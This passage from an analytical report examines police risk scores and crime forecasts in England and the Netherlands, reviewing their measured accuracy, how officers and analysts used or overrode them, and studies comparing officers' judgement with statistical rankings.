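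The clearest success was a man the dashboard ranked third, whom officers in Dudley had not known about. They found that he lived in Dudley, which made him their responsibility, but had committed 15 burglaries for car keys in other parts of the force's area. In another case, an officer noticed that nobody was managing the person ranked third, because the case had not yet gone through court. Both discoveries came from the harm score and required no prediction. Officers might have found the same people from a list of recent charges sorted by home address.

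Officers who relied on the dashboard had other embarrassing surprises. One officer drew up a list of people for colleagues, who replied that those people were in prison. The lab had no prison data. Its evaluation recommended hiding prisoners from the dashboard until three months before their release, which would presumably require that data.

The missing suspects were a bigger problem. One officer knew of a young person with 18 open investigations who did not appear on the dashboard, partly because charge rates were low. In the year to date, police had achieved a charge or other "positive outcome" in only 7.5% of residential burglaries and 9% of robberies, so a score based on those outcomes missed most offending. The score also worked poorly for domestic abuse, where victims often withdraw their support for a case and police record many incidents that are not crimes. The officer had good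 reason to give weight to the 18 open investigations, which do not prove guilt but are a specific, checkable fact that the score did not include.

Officers used the forecast less. Most of those in the internal evaluation said that the training had explained it badly, and several managed groups to whom other rules applied. As the lab had intended, the inspectors sometimes passed its list to neighbourhood teams, who could consider the people on it for the flex cohort. But an officer who sent the teams similar lists from the harm score didn't know whether any of the names were new to the teams.

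### Insufficient evidence, and the force's reply

Babuta concluded that the trial had not produced enough evidence to support wider use of either part. The study could not show whether the dashboard had succeeded or failed, because it looked at how officers used the dashboard and did not test its accuracy or its effect on offending, and the force had set no criteria for success. Babuta recommended setting criteria, evaluating the dashboard against them for a fixed period, and stopping the project if the dashboard did not meet them. The forecast would need a separate controlled study before officers used it operationally.

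The force replied that there was "a demonstrable need for a harm score", and in its evaluation it recommended improving the dashboard and giving it to every offender management unit. The two units did need a way to rank people, because they had far more high-scoring people than their constables could review, but any reasonable ranking would meet that need. The force's reply gave no evidence that the harm score was better at choosing whom to review than the previous system or the officers' own lists. Its only suggestion for a controlled study of the forecast was that officers could start by recording scores and decisions in each person's management plan.

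### Three figures for precision

The force's evaluation also included new figures on the accuracy of the forecast. They fell sharply from one test to the next.

| | At build, on test data | Live, against everyone classed as high harm | Live, against people newly becoming high harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | Before use | September 2021 to April 2022 | Two months from October 2021 |
| Sensitivity | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.56 |
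| Specificity | 0.997 | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| Precision | 0.96 | 0.38 | 0.005 |

A small drop in specificity can explain the first fall, from 0.96 to 0.38, because most people are not high harm. The share of those people whom the model wrongly flagged rose from 0.3% to 7%, a more than twentyfold increase, although the force described the sensitivity and specificity as similar to before.

Neither figure measures what offender managers most wanted to know. Both tests compared the forecast with everyone classed as high harm, apparently including people who were already in that group when the forecast was made. A model can do well on such a test by identifying people whose scores are already high, and officers could find those people without a forecast.

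The third test covered people who newly became high harm. Its precision was 0.005, meaning that one flag in 200 was correct. The test was unfair because the forecast covered two years, but the lab compared it with about two months of events, in which only 345 people became high harm. A flagged person who became high harm in the third month counted as an error, even though the forecast might have been right.

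A rough calculation suggests that the short period explains only part of the low precision. A sensitivity of 0.56 means that the model had flagged about 193 of the 345, and a precision of 0.005 then implies about 39,000 flags. If people kept becoming high harm at the same rate for two years, and the model kept identifying the same share of them, precision would be about 0.06. This could be too low, because some of the 39,000 may already have been high harm and so could not newly become so. But it is far below 0.38, let alone 0.96.

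The list had low precision but still contained some information, as in the earlier base-rate example. On the same figures, flagged people were roughly ten times as likely as unflagged people to become high harm in those two months.

By then the lab was rebuilding the model, partly because of the unexplained jump in January 2022. It reported early results with a sensitivity of 0.82 and a specificity and precision of 0.98. These figures are hard to reconcile with the overall accuracy of 0.95 it also reported. Given that sensitivity and specificity, the precision would require about half the people in the test to be high harm, while the accuracy would require about a fifth. The lab compared these results with those from the original build, but gave no new figure for people becoming high harm for the first time.

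### The knife-crime forecast

The lab first proposed its knife-crime forecast in March 2020, and in July 2021 the committee advised the force to proceed with minor amendments. West Midlands Police's *Evaluation of the predictive tools for short term forecasting of Knife Crime* (2023) covers the testing phase, which began in April 2022. The tool uses two years of data and the trend over the last 20 weeks to predict the number of knife crimes causing injury in each square kilometre of the force area over the next four weeks.

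Only 13 people could open the dashboard. Three worked in the lab, and the others were senior officers or members of the intelligence team for Project Guardian, a Home Office-funded scheme against serious youth violence. An inspector on the team handled requests for access. The force kept the group small so that no commander would deploy officers based on the prediction alone. Commanders instead received a recommendation from analysts. The lab had trained these analysts and discussed changes to the model with them.

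The dashboard updates every week. The analysts look for neighbourhoods with two or more predicted offences, a threshold they can change depending on how many squares it produces and how much time they have. They then review recent offending in those places and offending at the same time last year. They also consider current intelligence reports and what local intelligence liaison officers know. If there are signs of tension between gangs, they consult the team that covers organised crime.

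The analysts use all this to recommend where to send the Guardian taskforce, a unit of 26 officers, for the next four weeks. The recommendation goes to the force's monthly tasking board, where an assistant chief constable decides. Each month the analysts also compare the predicted offending with what happened, review what the taskforce did, and report back to the boards concerned.

The taskforce works in an area smaller than a council ward, under the direction of the local inspector. It may patrol, search parks for hidden weapons, set up knife arches or refer vulnerable young people to support services. In four weeks in late 2022 it made 27 arrests, carried out 72 stop and searches, recovered 15 weapons and made 12 referrals. The forecast does not identify individuals, but it affects them because officers in the chosen area decide whom to stop.

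During testing the forecast had an average sensitivity of 17%, a specificity of 97% and a precision of 36%. It missed about five in six of the squares where a knife crime took place, and about one in three of the squares it flagged had one. These figures imply that knife crime occurred in roughly 9% of squares in a given period, so a flagged square was about four times as likely as an average square to have a knife crime.

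The lab had chosen this balance to avoid sending officers to places where nothing would happen. It compared the forecast with the traditional hotspot map that analysts would otherwise have used. The map flagged far more of the squares with knife crime, but also many more squares without any. The forecast's precision was about 47% higher, and its errors in predicting the number of offences were 18% smaller.

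Low sensitivity is tolerable when there is only one taskforce to deploy, since 26 officers couldn't cover most of the squares anyway. But treating unflagged squares as safe would be a serious mistake. If a neighbourhood commander withdrew ordinary patrols from them, most of the places where knife crime was about to happen would lose those patrols.

### The move to Walsall

The force gives one detailed example of the forecast affecting a decision. The taskforce had spent most of 2022 in Birmingham West, where the model consistently predicted more knife crime than elsewhere. At the end of November, Walsall had six offences involving knives in a fortnight. The analysts recommended moving the whole taskforce out of Birmingham for the first time in 12 months, and the chair of the board agreed without waiting for the usual four-week period to end.

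The offences in Walsall prompted the move, and nothing in the force's account suggests that the model had predicted them. Violence in the Birmingham West patrol areas had fallen, and the model's weekly update predicted that it would stay low. The force says this gave the analysts confidence to move away from traditional hotspots. An analyst could also have argued for staying, on the grounds that violence was low because the taskforce was there.

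While the taskforce was in Walsall, Birmingham West had a murder and six knife-related events. The force imposed an order there that lets officers search people without reasonable suspicion, and the taskforce went back for two days to help. In Walsall, the taskforce made arrests, recovered weapons and caught people wanted for firearms offences in Birmingham West.

The decision may well have been sensible, because the analysts weighed recent events against a forecast and the board reversed part of it when the facts changed. But nobody can tell from one case whether the forecast improved the outcome, especially one the force chose to illustrate the forecast's value. The fall in violence in the Birmingham patrol areas is also weak evidence, because the force offers no comparison with similar areas that had no taskforce.

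### Why only one tool became routine

The two tools' accuracy doesn't explain the difference. Measured against everyone classed as high harm, the offender model had a live precision of 38%, slightly above the knife-crime forecast's 36%, and far higher sensitivity. The tests measured different things, but an officer given only those numbers might have expected the offender model to be the one that survived.

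The knife-crime forecast informed a specific monthly decision about where to send one taskforce. The assistant chief constables who chaired the boards came to expect predictions in the analysis before they decided. Knife crime was also a priority for the force, which had recorded 706 stabbings of people under 25 in 21 months. This mattered, because a companion forecast of serious violence, built by the same lab for the same analysts, fell out of regular use when the force's priority narrowed to youth violence involving knives. The offender dashboard was not tied to a particular decision, and many of its users already had to follow probation scores or court orders.

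The users differed too. A handful of analysts worked with the knife-crime forecast throughout the month and could call the lab when something looked wrong. Their job already involved combining sources, so they were used to working with incomplete information. The offender managers had one short training session and then had to look up each name in a separate system to see why the score was high.

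Errors about people are also easier to notice and harder to forgive than errors about places. An offender manager who knows a dangerous teenager sees at once that the name is missing, and may look foolish for presenting colleagues with a list of prisoners. Nobody knows a square kilometre in the same way, and if no one is stabbed there for four weeks, the prediction may have been wrong or the patrols may have worked, so no analyst will lose face.

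It helped that the lab could compare the knife-crime forecast with a hotspot map every week. The offender dashboard's supporters had no similar comparison to show a sceptical sergeant. Even so, routine use of the forecast does not show that it brought any benefit. The lab wrote the knife-crime evaluation itself, and it contains no interviews with analysts and no independent study like Babuta's. An outside survey of the taskforce's constables might have found the forecast less popular.

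### What became of the offender model

After the trial, the lab's main concern was that the harm score left out suspects. In West Midlands Police's *RFSDi/IOM Model* (2023), the lab asked the committee to let it add them, and said it would otherwise go back to an older, simpler score that had included them. The paper's three options for the forecast were to rebuild it with suspect data, keep running it on the existing scores, or decommission it. The paper noted that inspectors were using the forecast to recommend people to neighbourhood teams.

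By June 2024 the force had designed a new dashboard with the harm score but without the forecast, and planned to test it in two units. Babuta's recommendations for the forecast had included a controlled evaluation and a warning label beside its predictions. When the lab reported on these recommendations, it noted that the new dashboard would contain only the harm score. West Midlands Police also did not include the forecast in its December 2025 list of machine-learning models in use. The force seems to have dropped the forecast, but none of these papers records a formal decision to decommission it or gives poor accuracy as the reason.

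The harm score's absence from the same list means little, because the list covers only predictive machine-learning models, and the score does not use machine learning or make predictions. The score's future depended on the argument about including suspects. Including them would raise the number of people with a score from about 332,000 to 854,300. The lab said that the spread across the bands would stay much the same, and that offender managers already looked at suspect records by hand. The lab would exclude anyone investigators had ruled out, but include people still under investigation and people whom police believed responsible but had not charged.

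The committee discussed this in June 2024. According to the minutes (West Midlands Police and Crime Commissioner, *Ethics Committee*, 2024), several members objected that people who had never been charged could enter the system. They said this conflicted with the presumption of innocence and might make existing disparities worse. Others replied that leaving the data out could also cause harm, particularly in domestic abuse cases, and one thought the law might now require police to use it. Two members said they could not ethically approve the project.

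The committee asked for a check to prevent anyone from entering offender management solely because of suspect data, and again asked for more information. The score does not return to the agenda in the minutes for September (West Midlands Police and Crime Commissioner, *Ethics Committee*, 2024) or December.

The disagreement shows why it is hard to satisfy both officers and the public with one score. The committee had welcomed the exclusion of suspects because it protected people whom police had not charged. But the exclusion was one of the main reasons offender managers distrusted the score. They still considered suspects when making decisions, so the protection applied much less to those decisions than to the score.

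### The stalking model

The December 2025 list includes one forecast about people, a model that predicts whether stalkers and harassers will go on to commit high-harm crimes. It has a counterpart for victims. The project began with West Midlands Police's *Analysis of stalking and harassment offenders to predict offending patterns* (2022), which cited research suggesting that stalking may be a key sign of serious harm to come. By the time of the force's *Harmful Stalking and Harassment offenders and the Estimation of future risk* (2023), the lab had considered full criminal histories and the text of crime logs as possible inputs. The lab later tried using a large language model to extract more information from free text, but gave up because the small gain in accuracy was not worth the work.

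In December 2024 the lab told the ethics committee that the model had a specificity of 0.95 and a precision of 0.54. The lab wanted to use the model's forecast as one of many factors in deciding which cases should go to a MARAC, a meeting where police and other agencies plan how to protect people at high risk of domestic abuse. The presenters said that the existing process relied on a set of questions about risk, was largely unscientific and faced huge demand.

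A precision of 0.54 means slightly more than half of the people flagged go on to commit the predicted crime, which is high for this kind of forecast. But the minutes, the West Midlands Police and Crime Commissioner's *Ethics Committee* (2025), do not report the model's sensitivity. Without it, nobody can tell how many future serious offenders the model misses, and those are the cases where a woman may be killed without any agency having discussed her. The presenter also said that an absence of new data is informative because a person police hear nothing about is unlikely to escalate. This may hold on average, but there is also no new data when a frightened victim stops calling the police. An officer who knows why she stopped should give that more weight than the low score.

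Members were concerned about how the model would influence decisions and how the force would communicate its uncertainty. They thought it was too early to judge the model and asked to see it again after a structured evaluation. The *West Midlands Police Data, Technology and Operational Ethics Panel Annual Report 2024/25* repeats the request, along with concerns about false positives and negatives. The committee, now renamed a panel, can only advise, and by December 2025 the force was using the model.

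## How officers and analysts describe and use scores elsewhere

Most constables and sergeants in the West Midlands trial saw no benefit in their dashboard, but officers in another English force had used risk scores since 2016 and spoke well of them. For *Algorithmic policing*, Marciniak (2022) interviewed seven people there in 2018, for about an hour each: a business intelligence manager, a tasking coordinator, a chief inspector, a neighbourhood sergeant, a detective chief inspector and two offender managers. He chose the mid-sized force, which he does not name, because contacts in several forces considered it one of the more advanced.

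Marciniak's access partly explains the praise. The business intelligence manager, who was responsible for getting colleagues to adopt the software, gave him a list of "power users", people who had sent the developers feedback or ranked high in the software's usage log. They showed him an anonymised version of the system, but he did not watch any tasking meetings. His study therefore describes how people who want to use a score say they use it.

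### How the score worked

The software, which Marciniak calls DataVis, multiplied a person's estimated risk of reoffending by a harm score. The risk estimate came from a decision tree, a model that repeatedly splits people into smaller groups based on their records. The developers trained it on two years of data about prolific offenders. The model used only the types and number of a person's offences, the time since the last one and the average gap between them. For the harm score, each type of crime had a value, such as 100 for murder or 40 for burglary, and the software added up the values over the person's whole criminal career. Both numbers were supposed to use only offences that had led to a conviction or were still before the courts.

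Multiplying the two numbers can give very different people the same score. Suppose one man committed ten burglaries years ago and has a 20% risk of reoffending, while another committed four recently and has a 50% risk. Both would score 80, although the first may have calmed down and the second may be getting worse. Officers could tell them apart because the screen also showed the two numbers separately, along with the share of the harm that was recent. The chief inspector described seeing that a score had gone up "all because of historical stuff" and deciding nothing needed doing.

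The developers had trained the model on prolific offenders, but the software scored every suspect and convicted offender in the force's database. Its estimates for people with short records were therefore based on data about people quite unlike them. Marciniak did not test the software's accuracy. The officers knew only roughly how it calculated the scores, although it included a spreadsheet that explained the method. They trusted a high score because they could open the person's file and find recent, serious offences. Reading the file is a good way to check the record, but it does not test the forecast, because such a person will look like a plausible risk whether or not they offend again.

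### From a ranking to a decision

Officers started by filtering the list. An offender manager might keep only people living locally, then sort them by how recently they had offended. The chief inspector filtered by release date to see who would soon be back in the neighbourhood. Filtering made the list manageable, but it also meant that officers' existing priorities determined which high scores they saw.

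They then looked at the names at the top. Many were familiar, and the score only confirmed what the officer already thought. If a name was new, the officer opened the case files to find out what had raised the score. The chief inspector told Marciniak about a woman who had appeared on the force's "most wanted" list. Police had arrested her and more than 20 other people in a murder inquiry. They had not charged her, but the arrest had raised her score. Officers read the records and took her off the list. The arrest should not have counted under the force's rules, and Marciniak treats the case as a data error. Such errors were easy to make because, as one offender manager pointed out, a single tick box determined whether someone was recorded as a suspect or a witness.

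The chief inspector also gave an example of the opposite. A very worried neighbour phoned about a domestic incident, and the officers who attended reported that it involved two brothers. The incident then appeared on DataVis with a very high score, and a colleague looked into why. According to the chief inspector, the history of the young man who had made the threat showed that he "could go and grab a knife and stab his brother". This surprised the chief inspector, although the information had been in police files all along. The force put much stricter safeguards in place.

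In both cases the score prompted someone to read the files, and the information in them determined the decision. Both decisions sound sensible, but Marciniak had only the chief inspector's account of them, which does not cover what the woman or the young man did afterwards. The discovery about the two brothers also depended on a colleague who had the time and curiosity to ask about an odd result.

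Officers also weighed the scores against problems that DataVis could not register. The detective chief inspector recalled a woman who started receiving things through the post. These escalated to death threats, someone left animals for her, and then someone stabbed her. The case had moved fast, and there was no earlier offending to produce a high score. The neighbourhood sergeant described a more everyday problem, people involved in drugs and regular low-level offending in the city centre, who mattered a great deal to residents but scored too low on DataVis to be a priority. The sergeant said that good neighbourhood officers could explain why the data had missed something, not just say that it was wrong. That is a useful standard for any officer who wants to set a score aside, because colleagues can check the explanation.

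The last difficulty was that the list kept changing. The chief inspector expected a couple of new names at the next tasking meeting, one or two weeks away, but working with someone took three to six months. If the team took on two new people every fortnight, it would soon be working with 13 to 26 people at once. The chief inspector instead tried to manage "maybe the top one or two", and chose them by instinct because the force had no policy on when to drop one person for another. Whether someone received attention could therefore depend on who else the team was working with when that person reached the top of the list.

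It also depended on whether they seemed ready to accept help, which no score measured. The sergeant had seen a rough sleeper trying to fill in housing forms in a doorway and took this as a sign that the person might now accept support. Detectives prioritised arresting other high scorers, even for minor offences, so a shoplifter with a high score could take priority over one with a low score who had stolen the same things. Marciniak worries that cuts to social services would leave arrests and court orders as the main response to a high score, whatever the force had intended.

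### Fear of blame

The keen users valued the score because it might show them something they had missed. One offender manager said that his team could not monitor everyone arrested for burglary or robbery, and that DataVis showed them people they had not seen before. But if the team overlooked one of these people, there would be a record of the warning. The chief inspector dreaded a serious incident after which someone would say, "It was there. Why didn't you do it?"

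Officers could disagree with a score. But senior officers at tasking meetings, who had less direct knowledge of the people concerned, used the scores as a reference point, and anyone who wanted to ignore one had to justify it. Marciniak calls the score an "obligatory passage point", a term from the sociologist Michel Callon, because officers had to address it whatever they decided.

This narrows their discretion because the two possible mistakes have such different consequences for the officer. If an inspector sends someone to visit a harmless man with a high score, the man suffers most of the harm and the next meeting will probably not discuss it. If the inspector decides against a visit and the man then stabs somebody, investigators will find the score and the inspector's decision on file. An inspector who thinks the score is wrong therefore has a personal reason to act on it anyway, even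 though the formal authority to overrule it has not changed.

Writing down the reasons for a decision gives officers some protection. The chief inspector was content not to act on a high score as long as "at least we looked at it and made that decision". Marciniak notes that Robinson (2003) in Britain and Hannah-Moffat and colleagues (2009) in Canada found something similar in probation, where scores made decisions easier to defend. However, if a force demands reasons only from officers who ignore a high score, agreeing with the score becomes the easier choice. West Yorkshire's rule that supervisors must give reasons whether or not they put a person forward is fairer, since both choices take the same effort.

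Senior officers elsewhere have described the same pressure. Jansen (2024), in *The Practice of Predictive Identification*, drew on 12 interviews with specialist and senior officers in the Netherlands and Britain, part of a larger project from 2019 to 2021. Experts introduced the first interviewees, who then suggested others. The interviewees worked on four tools for scoring people, or ran the districts or innovation programmes involved. London's Metropolitan Police, whose scoring of alleged gang members had been heavily criticised, declined to take part. Four senior officers said that prediction created expectations the police could not meet or did not want. One Dutch district chief said that after serious incidents politicians tended to look for who was responsible. Jansen concludes that a forecast creates a "perverse" incentive to intervene, if only to avoid blame if the predicted harm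 occurs.

Dutch officers also had a legal reason to stick to a list. A senior information officer who worked on a list of prolific offenders knew of people who belonged on it but did not qualify, for example because a kidnapping charge did not count towards the criteria. The officer would not add them. The list led to intrusive interventions by administrative decision, without a court order, and the published criteria justified choosing one person over another. Exceptions would have undermined that justification for everyone on the list. This is a more respectable reason than fear of blame, but following the list strictly excludes people whom the team has good grounds to include. The same officer thought mistakes near the cut-off mattered little, because people just below it often had as many problems as those just above.

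None of this shows how often officers act on a score they disbelieve. Babuta interviewed seven police and criminal justice practitioners in February and March 2021, before the West Midlands trial. Some of them worried that officers would be reluctant to contradict an algorithm, but they were senior officers or experienced practitioners describing a risk they foresaw. Marciniak's chief inspector also described a fear and gave no example of an officer being punished for ignoring a score. Fear can still change how officers behave, but interviews alone cannot measure by how much.

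### Analysts who replaced the forecast

In the Netherlands, researchers watched analysts gradually stop using a forecast that their managers thought they still used. *In the Land of the Blind, the One-Eyed Man Is King* (Waardenburg, Huysman and Sergeeva, 2022) reports on 31 months of fieldwork with the Dutch police, from October 2016 to April 2019. Waardenburg spent 565 hours observing an intelligence department of about 15 people in a large city, and helped with some of their work. The team also interviewed 33 people, including analysts, data scientists, police managers and patrol officers. Because Waardenburg was there for so long, she could see what the analysts did as well as what they said about it.

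The forecast came from the Crime Anticipation System (CAS), which the Dutch police built themselves. It divides the country into squares of 125 by 125 metres and predicts where and in which four-hour blocks crimes such as burglary are most likely over the coming week. It uses three years of crime records and 47 variables, such as the time since the last burglary and the number of one-parent households. The managers who assigned patrols did not want to use CAS directly ("You lost me at http," one of them told an analyst), so the analysts had to translate its maps into advice.

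At first the analysts copied out the predictions. They had to check 42 blocks of time for each of four types of crime, and the result was a long document that managers found too vague to act on. Both managers and analysts wanted to know why a crime was likely in a particular place, because the reason affected what police should do. One analyst said he could suggest patrols if a square was red because of past burglaries, but if it was red because wealthy people lived there, it would be better to warn residents and get them to improve their locks.

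The data scientists gave the analysts a list of the variables but could not tell them which ones lay behind a given prediction. Their team argued that the mathematics was so complex that it probably went beyond human reasoning. That seems too strong, because CAS uses logistic regression, which adds up a weighted contribution from each variable. The developers could have listed the largest contributions for any square, and one analyst said that even a top three would help. Such a list would have shown whether a prediction depended mainly on recent crime or on the kind of people who lived there, though it would not have proved what was causing the burglaries.

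Left to investigate for themselves, the analysts found at least one real weakness in CAS, which often predicted burglaries in the morning. When people come home from work to find that someone has broken in, the police record a period, such as 8 am to 6 pm, and the analysts worked out that CAS was using only the start of it. They suggested a different calculation, but the data scientists replied that theirs was the "only scientifically proven method". The analysts were probably right on this point, because a burglary that could have happened at any time during the day is poor evidence for a morning patrol.

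Other changes they made are harder to defend. They cut the time blocks they presented from an average of 28 to five, and the places from 56 to two. They also deleted burglary predictions for places that had no burglaries the week before. A forecast is most useful when it identifies a place that last week's crimes do not, so this rule removed the predictions that could have given them new information. Two analysts once chose two new hotspots over two familiar ones because they thought patrol officers would otherwise get bored.

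Eventually the analysts asked for a spreadsheet-based tool. It summarised past crimes and made no predictions, but they could see how it worked. They decided what the problem was, then sometimes checked CAS to see whether its forecast matched. Using a forecast this way can make analysts more confident without changing their minds. The analysts presented their advice to managers on a single slide with no sources, and the managers usually followed it. The head of the intelligence department thought managers should not be bothered with which tools the analysts had used for a recommendation.

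Patrol officers also deferred to advice that they took to be the algorithm's. Before a shift in June 2018, an analyst searched police databases, linked a suspect to a CAS prediction of nuisance and added him to the slide by hand. Several officers objected that he was a far more serious criminal and that watching him for nuisance was ridiculous. The commander overruled them on the grounds that the intelligence staff must have had a good reason for naming him. The officers were disputing a colleague's guess, but they had little chance of winning the argument because the guess appeared beside a forecast.

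While the analysts were still interpreting CAS for the managers, the station won a national award for cutting burglaries by 47% in a year, and managers gave much of the credit to the algorithm. The researchers point out that burglary may have fallen for other reasons, such as criminals moving into cybercrime. By then the analysts were also deleting most of the predictions and adding information of their own. The study shows that the analysts gained influence, but it reports no comparison of the original and edited predictions with the burglaries that followed, so it doesn't show that their judgement was better than the system's.

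Analysts in Germany and Switzerland also vetted automated alerts before passing them on. Egbert and Leese (2020) found that these analysts adjusted settings, corrected the data and overruled results. Marciniak notes that deciding as a team made it easier for them to overrule the software. Team members can challenge each other's reasons and share the blame if an alert they rejected proves correct. This may be better protection than leaving one officer to disagree with a score alone.

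### "We knew that"

Many British officers were less enthusiastic than Marciniak's power users. Sandhu and Fussey (2020), in *The ‘uberization of policing’?*, interviewed 40 members of four large police organisations in 2017 and 2019, including frontline officers, detectives, analysts, and people who were designing the technology or writing the policy for it. Senior staff at headquarters helped them find participants, who then recommended others. The researchers also sat on police ethics panels and attended workshops.

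A chief inspector was working on a smartphone app that would direct officers to hotspots the way Uber directs its drivers, and might give them a task such as a 20-minute foot patrol. Officers would earn points for going, and the force could publish their scores. The chief inspector hoped this would draw officers into the side streets and away from the city centres and main roads where they liked to drive.

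Officers who had tried predictive tools often complained that the predictions were obvious. The head of a digital policing unit said it was no surprise to hear that shop theft would be concentrated in shopping centres. A detective inspector who had tested a tool for domestic violence found that it recommended the people and places she already had in mind. "Well no shit, we knew that," she said. Specialists in particular crimes were especially sceptical, partly because victims often do not report those crimes, so many cases are missing from the data.

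These complaints deserve some weight, since a tool that only repeats what a specialist knows wastes the specialist's time. But people easily feel they knew something all along once they have seen it, and nobody had asked the detective inspector to write her own list first. Even if she would have named nine out of ten of the people on the tool's list, its value would depend on the people she missed. Marciniak's officers also recognised most of the names at the top, and the domestic incident that surprised the chief inspector was an exception.

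Bias was the other main complaint. One officer said that because police disproportionately stopped young black men, a forecast built on stop-and-search data would lead them to target young black men. Another said that when officers go to hotspots, "hotspots get hotter". Many wanted officers to keep the final decision as a safeguard. However, the bias they described came from officers' own decisions about whom to stop and what to record. An officer who knows something specific about a place or a person can correct a biased forecast, but general experience of policing the same streets may contain the same bias.

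The most sceptical officers said they would switch the tools off, or leave them on and rarely follow them. Sandhu and Fussey call this a token use of the technology. They did not observe these officers on patrol, so some may have followed the predictions more or less often than they said. If many officers use an app this way, a force that counts log-ins will overestimate the app's influence. The force Marciniak studied identified some of its power users from log-in records.

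Scepticism among patrol officers extends beyond Britain. Marciniak cites American research with similar findings, including work by the sociologist Sarah Brayne, who did fieldwork with the Los Angeles Police Department. Brayne also found, as Jansen recounts, that having large amounts of data made the department keener to collect more and to connect its databases. Officers there who ignore a forecast may still help to build the next one, because the reports they file go into the data.

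### Changing the inputs

Staff who disagree with a score can sometimes change what goes into it. Marciniak reports that Robinson and Hannah-Moffat et al. both found probation staff doing this. The staff used what discretion they had over the information they entered to get scores that matched their own judgement and to prevent what they saw as racial bias. Suppose a score of 20 or more puts someone under close supervision, and an officer who thinks that unnecessary arrives at 21. The officer can bring the total down to 19 by choosing slightly milder answers to two questions.

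The officer may well be right about the person, but anyone reading the file later will see a score and a decision that agree, with no sign that the officer doubted the result. If the officer had left the score at 21 and recorded an override, a supervisor could have questioned the reasons, and researchers could have checked how such cases turned out.

Police have less room to alter a score when software calculates it from existing records. Marciniak found that officers could do little to change a DataVis score except correct mistakes. Even accurate corrections can introduce bias, because officers check the files of people with surprisingly high scores but rarely those of strangers with low ones.

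Officers also affect future scores when they decide what to record. During the Dutch fieldwork, some patrol officers worried that a label such as "resistance perpetrator" would stay on a person's record for years after one bad day. When they caught a first-time shoplifter with something cheap, they sometimes persuaded the shop to accept a fine and a ban instead of an arrest, so that the person would stay out of the database. They were trying to be fair to the person and had no particular score in mind. But a model that later uses those records will treat someone they let off as having no history, and someone a stricter officer arrested for the same theft as a known offender.

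## Officers' judgement compared with statistical ranking

The detective inspector who said "we knew that" about a tool's recommendations had not written down her own list first. *Evidence vs. Professional Judgment in Ranking “Power Few” Crime Targets* collected such lists from 123 response officers and police community support officers (PCSOs) in Cambridgeshire. At shift briefings, a senior officer asked 83 of them to write down the ten streets in their area with the most crime, then the ten where crime did the most harm. They could not confer or look anything up. The other 40 did the same for suspects.

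### Naming the worst streets and suspects

The correct answers came from three years of the force's records. The researchers ranked every street and every confirmed suspect twice, by number of crimes and by the Cambridge Crime Harm Index. Officers scored a point for each name they gave that was in the top ten, in any order.

| Average score | Most crime | Most harm |
|---|---|---|
| Streets, named by police officers | 23% | 26% |
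| Streets, named by PCSOs | 30% | 35% |
| Suspects, named by police officers | 9% | 5% |

The 5% figure is probably too high, because the paper also reports that only two of the 40 officers named anyone in the top ten for harm, and neither named more than one. That would make the average 0.5%.

Officers with longer service or more time in the area were no better at naming streets, and confidence didn't predict accuracy. Officers in Cambridge and Peterborough were more accurate than those covering market towns and villages, at 35% compared with 16% for the most harmful streets. Six detectives who pooled their knowledge named none of the ten most prolific suspects in their area and one of the ten most harmful.

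These scores are low, but they measure the overlap between two short lists, so a near miss scores zero. Peterborough officers often named Crabtree, a group of residential cul-de-sacs where police had recorded 186 crimes in three years. It ranked 44th for number of crimes, so naming it scored zero, the same as naming a street with one crime. Officers also did much better than chance at naming suspects. The force had 21,151 confirmed suspects across six areas, or about 3,500 in each. Drawing ten names at random from one area would produce a top-ten suspect about once in every 35 lists, while the officers found nearly one per list.

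The test also relied on memory, and the officers who took it mostly answer emergency calls. An offender manager with a caseload of 20, or an analyst with the records open, might do much better. The result matters most for patrol, because response officers often decide from memory where to drive between calls. It is weaker evidence about prediction, because officers were tested on the previous three years. An officer who left out a prolific burglar because he had moved away would lose a point, although knowing about the move is useful for prediction.

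### Officers' maps in Northern Ireland

Police in Northern Ireland were already drawing maps of where they thought patrols should go, which they called "Waymarkers". Macbeth (2015), in *Evidence-Based vs. Experience-Based Targeting of Crime and Harm Hotspots in Northern Ireland*, compared these maps with crime records from 2012 to 2014 for the north-west, including Londonderry, some smaller towns and a large rural area. She analysed street segments (short stretches of road) and covered violence, burglary, vehicle crime, criminal damage and antisocial behaviour.

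More than 97% of the segments that officers had marked were not hot spots in the records (a precision below 3%), and officers had left out more than 60% of the segments that were (a sensitivity below 40%). How poor that precision is depends on the base rate. If one segment in 100 was a hot spot, a marked segment could still be nearly three times as likely as an average one to be hot, but if three in 100 were, the officers did no better than chance. Precision also falls when an officer draws a wide circle around one bad street, because every quiet street inside the circle counts as an error.

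The two methods also used different definitions of a hot spot. Macbeth explains that police usually choose hot spots each month from recent crimes, whereas she looked for streets where crime stays high for years. She argues that short-lived clusters shouldn't be called hot spots, because they tend to fade whatever police do. That is a good argument for sending long-term patrols to the persistent streets. But an officer who marks a street after four burglaries in a week may be right about the following week and still fail a test based on three years of crime data.

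The records were a good guide to where crime would be recorded again, as street segments' crime counts in different years had a correlation of about 0.8, where 1 would be a perfect match. For harm the correlation was only about 0.4, perhaps because a single serious crime can push a quiet street up the ranking for one year. A force that ranks streets by harm should therefore expect last year's list to be less reliable than one based on crime counts.

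Macbeth and Ariel later published the comparison as a journal article. They report that the statistical hot spots accurately predicted future incidents and that Waymarkers were "nearly always misplaced". They conclude that professional judgement is better suited to choosing what to do in a hot spot than to finding one. This seems sensible, though they tested only where officers would go.

### Offender lists in Philadelphia

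When Philadelphia's police set up a task force on gun violence in 2018, its detectives needed to choose whom to investigate. Ratcliffe and Kikuchi's *Harm-focused offender triage and prioritization* compared three lists of 60 people. Crime analysts in ten high-crime districts supplied the first, mostly from personal knowledge and recent management meetings. The task force's detectives supplied the second and could name anyone in the city. The researchers produced the third with a formula, which they applied only to residents of the ten districts.

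The formula started with about 3,150 people whom police had arrested for a gun crime in 2016 or 2017. It added up the seriousness of each person's lifetime arrests, counting each arrest fully for three years and then gradually less, down to 6% in the tenth year. The researchers removed people who were in jail. They also excluded drug arrests that involved no weapon, because an early version had given high ranks to people with one or two gun offences and many drug arrests. The formula therefore included some professional judgement about who belonged on the list.

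The formula picked the people with the highest harm scores, so its list was bound to have the highest average score. That average was 48, against 24 for the analysts' list and 21 for the detectives'. People on the formula's list also had more gun-crime arrests, an average of 5.4 against 3.1 for the analysts' list and 3.7 for the detectives', but those arrests had contributed to their harm scores.

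A fairer test would have compared the lists by who was later involved in shootings. Ratcliffe and Kikuchi mention that each list included several people who became victims of gun violence in the following year, but they don't give the numbers, so we can't tell which list had more.

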